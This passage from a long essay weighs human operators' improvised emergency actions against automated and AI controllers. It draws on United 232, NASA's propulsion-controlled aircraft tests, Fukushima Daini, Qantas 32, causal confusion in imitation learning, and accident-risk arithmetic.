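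Whether the novel action worked therefore depends on what counts as safety. It very probably prevented an uncontrolled descent and led instead to a crash that most people survived, but it did not make a normal landing possible, at least for human pilots.

An earlier crew had also tried to steer with unequal engine power, after their Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems in Japan in 1985; more than 500 people died. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) lists five aircraft types whose pilots had resorted to the throttles after major control failures in the previous 20 years. Most of those flights crashed. Counting only the celebrated cases would badly overstate how well operators' novel actions work.

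In April 1990 Douglas sent all DC-10 operators a letter setting out what the simulator pilots had learned about timing power changes, moving fuel between tanks to level the wings, and rehearsing an approach at altitude. It also advised pilots to aim towards the far end of the runway, since the nose tends to drop when the plane is close to the ground. Douglas said none of this guaranteed a successful landing, but much of what Haynes and Fitch had improvised was now written guidance. Douglas also designed a valve that would save part of one hydraulic system after similar damage, leaving pilots with some of the normal controls.

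### Nine kilometres of cable

At Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear plant with four reactors, the staff had to change the plant itself. The operator TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* records that the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck at 14:46 and that Unit 1 shut down automatically at 14:48. One power line from outside failed, but another kept working. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down and needs cooling for days. The tsunami that followed disabled much of the equipment that carried this heat to the sea. The site still had electricity, but it didn't reach the places where the staff needed it.

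*The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* describes how the plant's superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, had his team run cables from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away. He had rejected another proposal because it might have overloaded the cooling system of Unit 3. The cable was 5 centimetres thick and weighed about 5 kilograms per metre. Around 200 employees and contractors laid 9 kilometres of it past buildings and other obstacles in 30 hours, finishing late on 13 March. The job would normally take 20 people with construction equipment a month.

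Those figures imply about 45 tonnes of cable. They also suggest that the improvised method saved time but not labour. If everybody worked throughout, 200 people would put in 6,000 hours of work over 30 hours, while 20 people working eight-hour days for a month would put in roughly 3,500. Daini's advantage was being able to find 200 people at once and assign them a job outside their ordinary duties.

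All four reactors reached cold shutdown. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi plant, where cooling failed for much longer, three reactors melted down. Daiichi had also lost its outside power, while Daini had not, so the comparison does not show how much the cables contributed to the outcome. The case still closely fits the formal argument, because no setting of the switches in Daini's control room could have sent power through cables that had not been laid.

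Masuda also refused to draw on Unit 3. A new connection can spread a fault as well as relieve one, and he had to judge which equipment to leave alone while under pressure to restore the rest.

### How NASA automated the throttles

Bill Burcham, chief propulsion engineer at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, read about Flight 232 in the summer of 1989. *Touchdown* (Tucker, 1999), a history of the programme that followed, recounts that Burcham sketched a solution on a cocktail napkin during an airline flight. Newer aircraft had digital computers for both the flight controls and the engines, and he proposed linking them so that a computer could steer the aircraft with engine thrust. NASA named the result Propulsion Controlled Aircraft, or PCA.

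He started with an F-15 fighter simulator in which a colleague had locked the control surfaces. His first landing attempt ended short of the runway, but with practice he could land by moving the throttles himself. Burcham and Maine report in *Flight Test of a Propulsion Controlled Aircraft System on the NASA F-15* that the early simulations had been very optimistic and that manual control proved much more difficult in the air. NASA eventually tested manual throttle control in flight on nine aircraft types. Pilots could hold a course to within a few degrees in every one, but landing safely on a runway by hand remained exceedingly difficult.

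The computer's advantage was that it could measure the aircraft's motion continuously and make small corrections before a swing built up. Kolano reports that an F-15 landed safely under PCA in April 1993. *Flight Testing a Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft Emergency Flight Control System on an F-15* (Burcham, Burken and Maine, 1994) describes a pilot entering commands on a thumbwheel while the system positioned the throttles.

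The next aircraft was the MD-11, a three-engined airliner derived from the DC-10. Its pilot selected a climb or descent angle with a thumbwheel and a course over the ground with a knob. In simplified form, the software then calculated two thrust commands:

thrust change on both wing engines = *K*₁ × (error in flight-path angle) + *K*₂ × (that error accumulated over time) − *K*₃ × (pitch rate)

difference between the wing engines = *K*₄ × (error in bank angle) − *K*₅ × (roll rate) − *K*₆ × (yaw rate)

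The software aimed for a bank angle proportional to the course error, up to 20 degrees. The pitch-rate term damped the phugoid, and the roll and yaw terms damped Dutch roll, a quicker side-to-side weaving. PCA used the same kind of formulas as a conventional autopilot, so it was not a learned controller.

The MD-11 needed no new hardware, but engineers had to expand the range of actions its software could take. The engine computers normally accepted adjustments of only about 5 percent from the flight computer. Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker, changed the engine computers to accept commands over the full range of power.

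The aircraft made its first PCA touchdown at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 29 August 1995. Burcham and colleagues report four landings:

| Landing | Who set the course and descent | Descent rate at touchdown | Distance from centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pilot, by knob and thumbwheel | 4.5 ft per second | 25 ft |
| Second | Pilot, by knob and thumbwheel | 4 ft per second | On the centreline |
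| Third | Runway's radio guidance beams | 5 ft per second | 1 ft |
| Fourth | Runway's radio guidance beams | Less than 2 ft per second | On the centreline |

Only the last three landings used thrust alone. On the first landing, the descent was steepening at 30 feet and the safety pilot made a small correction with the elevator. Flight 232 had come down at 27 feet per second.

PCA still turned sluggishly. Pilots flying it in turbulence needed three or four approaches before they could line up reliably, more practice than a crew would have in a real emergency. Coupling the system to the runway's guidance beams solved that problem because the computer corrected small deviations at once. However, both coupled landings were in nearly ideal weather, and the claim that the system could handle moderate turbulence rests on simulation and analysis.

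In all four landings the hydraulics were working and the pilots left the controls alone. The engineers tested a real loss of hydraulic pressure separately, at altitude. Simulations had predicted that the unpowered ailerons would float upwards and make the aircraft settle at a higher speed. The ailerons did float upwards, but the nose rose and the speed fell by as much as it had been predicted to rise, bringing it close to the minimum for flight without flaps. The crew switched one hydraulic system back on to reset the tail before continuing. PCA then flew the aircraft normally with all three systems off, including a practice approach.

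The pilots found the action under pressure and without a procedure, but could not carry it out precisely enough to land safely. The software could, once the engineers had specified the action and given it access to the engines. This is good evidence that a machine can repeat an improvised action, and even improve on it, after someone has found it, but not that the machine would have found the action itself.

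### Why airliners did not adopt it

PCA could in principle have become standard equipment, and it required little more than software and training. Tucker gives several reasons why it had not. About two-thirds of the airliners then in service lacked the digital engine controls it needed and would keep flying for perhaps 25 years, and regulators were unlikely to mandate a safety measure for only part of the fleet. Tom Imrich, an FAA pilot who flew the demonstration, thought the concept very good but wrote that it needed more work before regulators could give it credit.

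NASA's engineers responded with cheaper versions. PCA Lite used the existing automatic throttle and the small thrust adjustments already possible on the engines. With PCA Ultralite, the pilot had to steer by hand, following a needle on the instrument panel.

The larger obstacle was that pilots would rarely need the system. Airlines would have paid to certify it and train pilots for an event that the industry believed would not recur, particularly after Douglas had changed the DC-10's hydraulics. Tucker counts more than half a dozen crashes from lost hydraulics in a generation. Jeff Kahler, an engineer on the project, estimated that of 100 PCA landings, 96 would be safe and the other four survivable. He drew on demonstration approaches and simulator runs, not on 100 landings by aircraft with real damage, so his figures are better read as a developer's hopeful estimate.

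Tucker also asks what PCA should be compared with. It would be used only when a normal landing was no longer possible, and it looks much better against the alternatives in that situation than against a normal landing. Cost is still an objection, because an airline would have to pay for the system on every aircraft even though very few would ever need it.

Defense Daily's *system enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* reported that interest in propulsion-only control revived after a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft near Baghdad in November 2003. The missile disabled all the hydraulics, and the three-man crew returned and landed by moving the throttles by hand. Their success shows that the NTSB's verdict on Flight 232 applied to that DC-10 and its damage, not to every aircraft without hydraulics. Even so, propulsion-only control did not become a standard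 feature of airliners.

Machines may often lack the actions that human operators improvise. Engineers can add such an action to a machine's action set, but somebody has to pay to develop, test and approve it, and the rarer the emergency, the harder that expense is to justify. A human operator may be able to take the same action even though nobody budgeted for it.

### Would wider access be enough?

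A defender of automation can reply that the limit comes from the controller's connections, not its software. On this view, a learned controller connected to every throttle, valve and switch that an operator can reach would have the same freedom as the operator.

This reply is strong for Flight 232, because the throttles were already there to use. A reinforcement-learning controller that could command each engine separately, and that trained in a simulator with failed hydraulics, might well learn to steer by thrust, because runs that kept the wings level would score higher. But someone would have to include that failure in the training, and the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all dismissed it as too unlikely to need even a written procedure. The simulator would also have to accurately model an aircraft in a condition nobody had flown. NASA's simulations were too optimistic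 about the F-15 and wrong about whether the MD-11 would speed up or slow down.

Wider access also creates new ways to fail. While the MD-11's engine computers accepted only 5 percent adjustments, a fault in the flight computer could change thrust only within that limit. Once the flight computer had full authority, the same fault could command idle or maximum power. The engineers therefore added protections, including limits on bank and flight-path angle and immediate disconnection if the pilot moved the throttles.

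The number of cases to check grows very quickly with the size of the plant. Twenty devices that are each either on or off have 1,048,576 combinations, and every further device doubles that number, even without counting the order and timing of the changes. Engineers cannot test them all, so they reduce the number with interlocks that block dangerous combinations and limits on what each program may command. These restrictions make it possible to verify the controller, but they also rule out novel actions, including some that an unforeseen emergency would call for.

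Human operators with wide access also make dangerous mistakes, and designers use interlocks to restrict them too. But a person can sometimes bypass an interlock by hand, or ask a colleague to, and has to justify it afterwards. Giving software a general power to bypass its interlocks largely removes the protection they provide.

Access to every switch would still not have helped at Daini, because the missing part was a physical cable. Laying it would have taken many robots that could drag heavy cable around obstacles across a damaged site and connect it safely at both ends. The job mostly requires strength, mobility and numbers, and robots with a plan to follow would not have to improvise.

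Tool substitution is a harder test because the robot has to find an object that can do the job of a missing one. The emergency-response program that swapped one fire truck for another could read each vehicle's properties from a list, but a robot in a damaged plant has to infer an object's properties. If it needs a lever to turn a stiff valve and finds a length of pipe, it can estimate the pipe's length and thickness from camera images and work out a grip, but the images may not reveal a crack or a weak alloy. It can test the pipe by pulling gradually harder if a slip would not damage the valve or something beside it. Language models can propose unusual uses for objects, but the robot still has to assess the object, work out how to grip it and test it. Picking a sensible substitute on a laboratory bench shows that a robot can choose an object, but is much weaker evidence that it could safely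 use that object on a pressurised system.

A robot that may pick up anything would also be difficult to approve because, unlike a valve controller, it has no known list of commands. Its designers can restrict how much force it uses, where it goes and what it touches. Keeping it away from live electrical equipment would be an obvious precaution, but that restriction would have ruled out connecting the cables at Daini.

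Calling people would be a cheaper way to expand what a controller can do. Software could work out that a pump needed power and ask a maintenance crew to run a cable to it, much as Masuda did. This would preserve much of what Daini's staff contributed, provided the crew was still employed, close by and familiar with the site. A company that automates its control room but keeps its maintenance workers therefore loses much less of its ability to take novel actions than one that removes both.

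## What operators know that records and training data leave out

A maintenance crew that knows its site well has information that its drawings and manuals lack. This information is part of operators' domain knowledge, which covers how the system physically works, how a particular installation behaves, and why colleagues do what they do.

Textbooks contain most of the physics. For example, a pilot arriving too high can dive, which adds speed, then slow down quickly using drag from the landing gear, flaps and speed brakes. Operators also link physical causes to signs that no instrument displays. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA psychologist Jon Holbrook gives the example of unusual weight on the controls, which may mean the fuel is out of balance.

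People get to know an installation by working there. The deputy fire chief at the burning chemical plant remembered that its two units had a similar structure, and pilots who regularly use an airport know how its queues move.

Operators also learn to read each other. A controller may ask for a steeper descent than a pilot would like because other traffic needs the space, and a pilot who understands this can suggest an alternative that suits both. Pilots listen for stress or uncertainty in a colleague's voice, which a written transcript would leave out.

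### The published route and the route flown

Safety researchers call the job as procedures describe it "work as imagined" and the job as people carry it out "work as done". They can measure the difference using arrival routes, the published paths that lead aircraft down towards an airport through a series of waypoints, many with altitude or speed limits.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) reports an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% fully complied with the published vertical and lateral profiles, even with a tolerance of 300 feet in altitude and a mile to either side.

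We can't conclude from this figure that crews improved on the procedure in the other 87.6%. Stewart and Matthews's *Objective Assessment Method for RNAV STAR Adherence*, a forerunner of the analysis, compared radar tracks with published routes at 24 airports. A flight that missed a single waypoint counted as noncompliant. The paper divided the number of compliant flights by all arrivals at the airport, and the tracks did not show what controllers had told each crew to do. On the median day in 2016, full compliance ranged from zero at Denver to a little over 20% at Memphis.

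Some deviations were probably deliberate. At certain waypoints, the altitude errors clustered at multiples of 1,000 feet, which suggests that controllers were assigning different altitudes. Other deviations may point to poor route design. Stewart, Matthews and colleagues found in *Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence* that the size of the altitude restrictions, steep flight paths and merging routes affected vertical deviations most.

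Others were mistakes. Stewart and Matthews also read 377 pilot reports about these routes. Confusion over the autopilot or flight computer accounted for 35% of the vertical deviations, and controllers' communications and changes to the route for 26%. The two can be connected, as when a controller changes the runway for a good reason, the crew has to reprogram the flight computer in a hurry, and somebody enters the wrong route. *How Air Traffic Control Intervention Effects Altitude Deviations* likewise attributes the risk to the interaction between automated descents and manual traffic control.

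About one flight in eight followed the published routes as written, so an AI controller trained only on those routes would not learn how most flights were flown. Training it on the radar tracks would include what people did, but the data would mix sensible adjustments with errors, without labels to tell them apart.

### What pilots and tower controllers told NASA

Holbrook and colleagues asked operators about the adjustments they make. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine work. They also interviewed 12 tower controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience, for about 45 minutes each. The controllers also filled in a questionnaire and discussed their strategies in groups of four.

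The researchers wanted to know how operators keep a system working through expected and unexpected changes, an ability they call resilient performance. They sorted the answers into four categories.

| Heading | Strategies that operators described | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Predict when a procedure, a colleague's knowledge or a resource will fall short; prepare an alternative | Plan to abandon the landing if the aircraft ahead does not leave the runway |
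| Monitor | Watch for signs that conditions have changed or the plan will stop working; watch one's own workload | Listen to other crews on the shared radio frequency |
| Respond | Adjust or negotiate the plan, share out tasks, get help, change priorities, or wait | Delay a decision until more information arrives |
| Learn | Compare the situation with past ones; know the formal rules; teach others | Pass upwind of a thunderstorm |

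Several of these strategies leave little or no trace in the record. A pilot who prepares an alternative but never needs it doesn't move any switches. Waiting for information can look the same as failing to notice the problem.

Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and they work several sessions in a shift. Nine said they made traffic decisions at least weekly that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven of those nine said they did so at least daily. Half said they improvised on standard procedures more than once a session. Inventing a workaround was less common, and three controllers chose one of the two lowest frequencies on the scale.

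These are rough estimates from a small, very experienced group. The controllers had heard the researchers explain resilience beforehand, which may have encouraged them to find it in their own work. "Improvisation" on the questionnaire covered efficiency and capacity as well as safety, so many of these cases would not count in the stricter sense.

### What the flight recorder shows

Holbrook and colleagues then looked for two of the strategies in data from aircraft flight recorders. To find pilots anticipating a shortage of time or space, they took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on approach and 500 that were not. They trained a neural network to estimate, from earlier readings, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. Then they searched the normal flights for cases where the estimate had risen high and then fallen.

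In one such flight, the selected speed was higher than usual for that stage. It then decreased, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed, and the estimated risk dropped sharply. In another, the pilot slowed a steep descent and the airspeed stopped rising. Both patterns are consistent with a pilot acting early to prevent a problem. The recorder could not show why the first aircraft was fast, what prompted either pilot to act, or why they chose those actions over others.

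The second analysis concerned how pilots manage priorities. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range, but they can choose when. In 478 of 980 departures from Barcelona, the crew did this check at the same right-angle turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. No crew did it before starting to taxi.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this is because pilots have less to think about at that turn, where they can probably see the queue for take-off and only one route remains. This is a plausible guess, and the researchers proposed interviewing pilots who use the airport to test it. One of their formal findings is that explaining the actions in recorded data requires accounts from the people who took them.

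### When a learner copies the wrong cue

The training log for a controller that learns by imitation usually omits the operator's reasons, the alternatives the operator rejected, and any cue the sensors did not pick up. On Flight 1549, the voice recorder captured the captain rejecting a landing at Teterboro Airport, but the flight data alone would have shown only a glide towards the river.

A learner can fill such gaps with whatever else accompanied the action, an error researchers call causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training example but may fail when someone moves the bowl.

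*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a standard example from driving. The training images include a dashboard light that is on when the driver brakes. Since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking a moment later, the light predicts the driver's next action very well. A model trained on these images may learn to brake when the light is on.

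Training can favour this mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a log contains 1,000 moments and ten hazards, each lasting ten moments. The driver brakes throughout each hazard, making 100 moments of braking. The light shows whether the brakes were on one moment earlier. The camera recognises a hazard in 70% of the moments when one is present, including the first moment of seven hazards, and never gives a false alarm.

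| Rule | Disagreements with the driver | Agreement | What happens when the rule drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when the camera recognises a hazard | 30 | 97.0% | The car brakes for hazards, with gaps |
| Brake when the light is on | 20 | 98.0% | The car never starts braking |
| Brake in either case | 13 | 98.7% | The car brakes once and never releases |

The light rule disagrees with the driver only at the start and end of each hazard, when the driver switches actions. Those 20 moments hardly affect the average, but they are the only times the driver makes a decision. Once the rule is driving, its own actions control the light, which is off at the start and stays off. The rule that best matches the log leaves the car stuck in the road after its first hazard, and the only usable rule is the one that matches the log least. Real training data is more varied and real learners combine many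 features, so the failure is usually only partial.

Experiments show the same weakness. *GABRIL* (2025) reports that marking the previous action on training images from Atari games considerably misled the learner.

Engineers can cover up a dashboard light once they know it is misleading the controller, but finding misleading features automatically is harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a robot controller that learns which features matter for a task and outperformed an otherwise similar controller without that step. However, its vision system turns images into 153,600 numbers. Each can be included or left out, so there are 2 to the power of 153,600 possible selections, far too many to test.

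Selecting features cannot help if the log leaves out the one the operator acted on. Suppose a pilot moves fuel between tanks because the controls feel heavy, but the log does not record the force on the controls. A model trained on that log can only connect the transfer with something the log does record, such as the time since take-off.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) states the problem formally. Basic imitation learning estimates P(*a* | *s*), how often the expert took action *a* when the recorded state was *s*. The causal question is what the expert would do if someone set the state to *s*. The two answers can differ when something unrecorded affects both the state and the expert's choice.

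Collecting more of the same data does not remove the difference. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), common methods for making imitators robust give some states more weight, cover more states or prepare for the worst mix of states. None of them changes the relationship between the expert's action and what the imitator can observe. The paper also cites a more hopeful result, that a model learning from its own runs can match an expert who observes more than it does, as its experience grows without limit. For rare emergencies, those runs would have to take place in a simulator.

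### Qantas Flight 32

An accident over Indonesia in 2010 shows how operators use knowledge that a log would miss. On 4 November, a turbine disc burst in the inner left engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), fragments pierced the left wing and cut bundles of wires. One bundle served several systems, and another, under the fuselage, contained the backup wiring for some of them. Fuel leaked from the wing, and the hydraulic and electrical systems were damaged.

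The A380's electronic monitor displays faults along with the procedures for dealing with them. It first warned of an overheating turbine, and many other messages followed. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated that it produced more than 120 checklists, according to one Flight Safety Australia article. Another, *The lessons of history*, explains how he coped. He remembered the Apollo 13 flight director Gene Kranz telling his team to concentrate on what still worked in their damaged spacecraft. De Crespigny did the same, aiming to build "basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left". For that he needed two wings and enough engines, fuel, electrical power and brakes.

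Answering a reader on QF32.aero's *QF32 Book* (2012) page, de Crespigny wrote that many of the fuel and hydraulic checklists were correct, but that failed sensors and faulty system logic had made many others wrong. So before acting on a checklist, the crew looked for signs in related systems that confirmed the fault. To do this, they had to know which systems affect one another and therefore which readings should agree.

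They also had time, unlike the crew of Flight 1549. They flew a holding pattern while they worked through the procedures, with help from extra pilots who were on the flight deck for a check and training exercise. They tested how well the aircraft could manoeuvre, then landed safely at Singapore.

The ATSB found that the crew had followed standard procedures and practices, so the flight is not an example of operators succeeding by departing from procedure. The procedures organised the work, and by Captain de Crespigny's own later account, the crew's knowledge helped them judge which messages to believe. QF32.aero's *ATSB Final Report on QF32* (2013) notes that the ATSB gave excellent details of what the pilots accomplished, but not why or how they acted. A controller trained on the flight's recordings would learn which switches the crew moved and which they left alone, but not which readings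 they had disbelieved.

### Other ways to capture the knowledge

Developers can train a learner in a physics-based simulator instead of relying on logs. The simulator uses equations for forces, heat and flow to calculate how a system behaves, including in states that no operator has recorded. The learner does not need to know the pilot's reasons, because it can try actions and see what they do. If it followed the dashboard-light rule, it would fail at the first hazard. This method addresses causal confusion well, so long as the simulator includes the effects that matter.

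Modellers have to anticipate the effects of a failure. On Qantas Flight 32, the ATSB found that after the turbine disc separated from its shaft, the engine behaved differently from what the manufacturer had expected from design and testing. The damage also exceeded the limits of the regulators' published model for predicting the effects of such failures. The ATSB recommended that the regulators add the lessons of the accident to their guidance, which would help with the next aircraft.

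A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant or aircraft that engineers keep up to date with that system's own sensor readings, so it can reflect a worn pump or a valve that sticks. It could also do some of what de Crespigny's crew did, by comparing each reading with the value the other readings imply. After severe damage, though, both the readings and the twin's map of how the parts connect may be wrong. Neither kind of model explains why an air traffic controller wants an aircraft to descend early, unless someone also models the controller.

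In interviews, operators can give their reasons and the alternatives they rejected, but they forget things and usually cannot explain their skill-based actions. Holbrook (2024), in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, adds that routine successes may seem too unimportant to report. His simulator study used cues to help pilots recall afterwards what they had been thinking. This method can recover more of the missing reasons, but it takes time with each pilot, and a few dozen interviews cannot provide enough examples to train a neural network. Engineers can still use the interviews to learn which cues to start recording.

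Better recording can supply some of those cues in quantity. *GABRIL* used an eye tracker to record where human demonstrators looked, and used the gaze data to steer the learner towards the relevant parts of the image. This required no extra work from the demonstrators and made the learner more robust to misleading features, but gaze data don't record what the demonstrators concluded from what they saw. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of airline pilots in a simulator, including video and audio, so that others can help to measure resilient behaviour. The published analyses are preliminary and do not yet show that a controller trained on the dataset would handle surprises better.

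Models trained on text can absorb far more than any operator could read. Manuals mostly describe the physics and how the work is supposed to be done. Incident reports add first-hand accounts of real events, and NASA's reporting system was receiving nearly 2,000 a week when Holbrook and colleagues studied it. But its forms had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, and only four for how air traffic control responded. All 12 controllers in the study had filed incident reports, and none had focused on what went well. They regarded adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do". A model that reads these reports will therefore learn much more about how things go wrong than about how operators prevent it.

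Organisations can fill some of these gaps. The controllers suggested 16 further actions that the forms could list, such as checking a pilot's intentions or cancelling a clearance. Some European airports already publish the distance that arriving aircraft can expect to fly. Controllers there shorten arrival routes so often that crews who plan for the full published route carry unnecessary fuel. *Improving Efficiency Through the Publication of Expected Distances* compares the distances aircraft flew with the full routes and the expected distances, using a year of flight tracks from Geneva, Munich and Rome Fiumicino. Where an expected distance is published, newcomers, human or machine, no longer have to learn it from experience.

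Somebody still has to notice that the figure is worth publishing and revise it when traffic patterns change. Operators are well placed to notice because the difference affects their work every day. A company that interviews its operators and then removes them keeps what they knew at the time, but it will need another way to learn how the installation behaves after the next modification.

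## How much human adaptation adds to safety, and how much it costs

Companies that want to replace operators usually argue from accident statistics that removing people should prevent most accidents. Holbrook and colleagues, the NASA group that interviewed pilots and controllers, put the share of aviation accidents involving human error at up to 80%. When Uber planned an air taxi service, it noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that companies would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

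Pilots do get tired, lose track of what the autopilot is doing and enter the wrong route, and some accidents would not happen without human pilots. But the 80% figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, and its definition of error is vague.

### What the 80% counts

The share of accidents attributed to human error varies by source. The FAA's *Risk Management Handbook*, citing the NTSB, attributes about 85% of accidents over 20 years to "pilot error", but the passage is about training student pilots and is not specific to airlines. *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, a book on classifying such errors, uses 70 to 80 percent and treats the makeup of that share as an open question. "Human error" can also include mistakes by mechanics, air traffic controllers and designers. Replacing pilots with software does not remove those groups' mistakes, and it adds mistakes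 by the people who build and train the software.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks the method of investigation inflates the share of accidents attributed to pilots. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she explains that investigators usually describe an accident as a chain of events and look for the cause in that chain. Pilots are almost always in it, so an investigator can always pick something they did as the cause. After enough investigations, people accept as fact that pilots cause most accidents.

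One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit a small hill. The software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, unless it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. It treated the aircraft as still flying, partly because the tyres were skimming over water. An investigator could classify this as pilot error, because of how he landed, or as design error, because of how the software detected a landing.

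Accident files also omit rescues. Investigators open a file when something has gone badly wrong, while a crew that prevents an accident may leave only a maintenance entry. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald in the Second World War. The military wanted to armour its aircraft where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap, since they record the losses and omit the flights that came home, but drawing conclusions from only one group can lead to the same mistake.

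In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) conclude that accident statistics give "a highly biased view" of operators. They examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome, including United 232 and Qantas 32. This sample is also biased, because they selected accidents that crews had handled well.

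Much of the work people do to prevent failures goes unrecorded. Anders Ellerstrand, a former air traffic controller in Sweden, remembers a new control system that crashed occasionally for reasons nobody understood. The technicians found that restarting part of it once a week prevented the crashes, and they did so until someone found a permanent fix. Ellerstrand (2024) says in *Dealing with Gaps* that staff see such work as normal and don't report it, so there are no statistics on how often people make up for a system's flaws.

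### Malfunctions on one flight in five

NASA tries to fill that gap by comparing the 80% with another figure. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2019 that 20% of flights have a malfunction "requiring flight crew intervention". They took this figure from the FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (2013), in which a government and industry working group examined how crews use automated flight systems.

The working group took the 20% from Line Operations Safety Audits of 9,155 flights worldwide. In these audits, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record threats and how the crew responds. The working group wrote that malfunctions "were noted to be a threat" on 20% of normal flights, which is a weaker claim than NASA's. It added that most malfunctions do not result in an accident or incident, although the crew must deal with them. The percentage does not distinguish minor malfunctions,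 such as a faulty backup pump, from serious ones, such as an engine fire.

A NASA team later used this number in a thought exercise in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of the main North American pilots' union. The team calculated that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. Twenty percent of 629,000 is 125,800, and dividing that by 0.8, the share of accidents blamed on human error, gives 157,250.

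That calculation counts every malfunction as an accident that a pilot prevented. BALPA, the British pilots' union, repeats the result and says the true rate is likely to be far higher, since the count covers only malfunctions. The count does omit other threats, such as bad weather, which the observers noted on almost 60% of flights. But the severity of those threats is unknown, so including them wouldn't show how many would have ended in a crash. Both unions also have an interest in the answer, and ALPA campaigns to keep two pilots in every airliner.

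The FAA working group also reviewed 26 accidents, and investigators had named a malfunction as a factor in only about four of them (15%). Malfunctions were therefore no more common in these accidents than on normal flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless or crews handle the dangerous ones extremely well, and we cannot tell which from these data. The comparison is rough because the group chose accidents that involved flight path control, and because investigators apply a stricter test when they call a malfunction a "factor" than observers do when they call it a "threat".

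Researchers still use the same count. Samu and Kiernan (2025), in *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management*, cite 20% of flights, alongside the familiar 70–80% figure for human error.

### A formula for the comparison

The two percentages measure different things, so setting one against the other settles nothing. Both have a place in a simple formula for the accident risk of a flight:

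accident risk per flight = *d* × (1 − *r*) + *e*

Here *d* is the rate of disturbances that would end in an accident if nobody handled them, *r* is the share of those from which the controller recovers, and *e* is the rate of accidents that the controller itself causes. With h for the human crew and a for the AI controller, replacement reduces the risk only if

*d* × (*r*ₕ − *r*ₐ) < *e*ₕ − *e*ₐ

The left side is the number of accidents the AI controller adds by recovering less often, and the right side is the number it avoids by causing fewer. People who quote the 80% are considering the right side, and those who quote the 20% are considering the left.

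The following numbers are illustrative. Holbrook and colleagues give the chance of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight as 2 in 10 million, or 20 in 100 million. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* reports a similar rate for 2021 to 2025, with one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or 1.8 in 10 million. Suppose the crew causes 80% of the accidents, and one flight in 10,000 has a disturbance that would be fatal if nobody handled it.

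| In 100 million flights | Human crew | AI controller that causes no accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents it causes | 16 | 0 |
| Dangerous disturbances | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Disturbances that end in an accident | 4 | Must be fewer than 20 |
| Share recovered | 99.96% | Must be over 99.8% |

A controller that never made a mistake of its own could therefore fail to recover from disturbances almost five times as often as the crew and still be safer. The 80% argument is right that this is a real advantage. But the controller would still have to save more than 99.8% of aircraft in serious trouble. If it caused half as many accidents as the crew, it would have to save more than 99.88%, and if it caused as many, more than 99.96%.

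The 80% probably also overstates *e*ₕ. When a crew mishandles an emergency that began with a failure, statisticians may record the accident as human error, but it counts as a failed recovery in the formula. The FAA working group found manual handling errors in over 60% of the accidents it studied, and these included wrong responses to an aircraft already out of its normal attitude. Suppose six of the crew's 16 errors were really failed recoveries. The crew would then have caused ten accidents and recovered from 99.9% of disturbances. An error-free controller would still need to recover from 99.8%, but it could then fail only twice as often as the crew, rather than five times as often.

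### How much depends on *d*

The example assumes a value for *d*, which nobody has measured well. The next table changes only *d* and keeps the total risk and the 80% share fixed.

| Flights with a disturbance that is fatal if unhandled | Crew's recovery rate | Rate an error-free controller must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
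| 1 in 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 5 | 99.99998% | 99.9999% |

The last row follows from the 157,000 figure if every malfunction is treated as a potential crash. At the other extreme, if crews never recovered from a dangerous disturbance, *d* would be 1 in 25 million flights. These two values differ by a factor of five million. A fairly crude controller would be an improvement under the first row's assumptions if it made no errors of its own, but almost no conceivable software would be good enough under the last row's.

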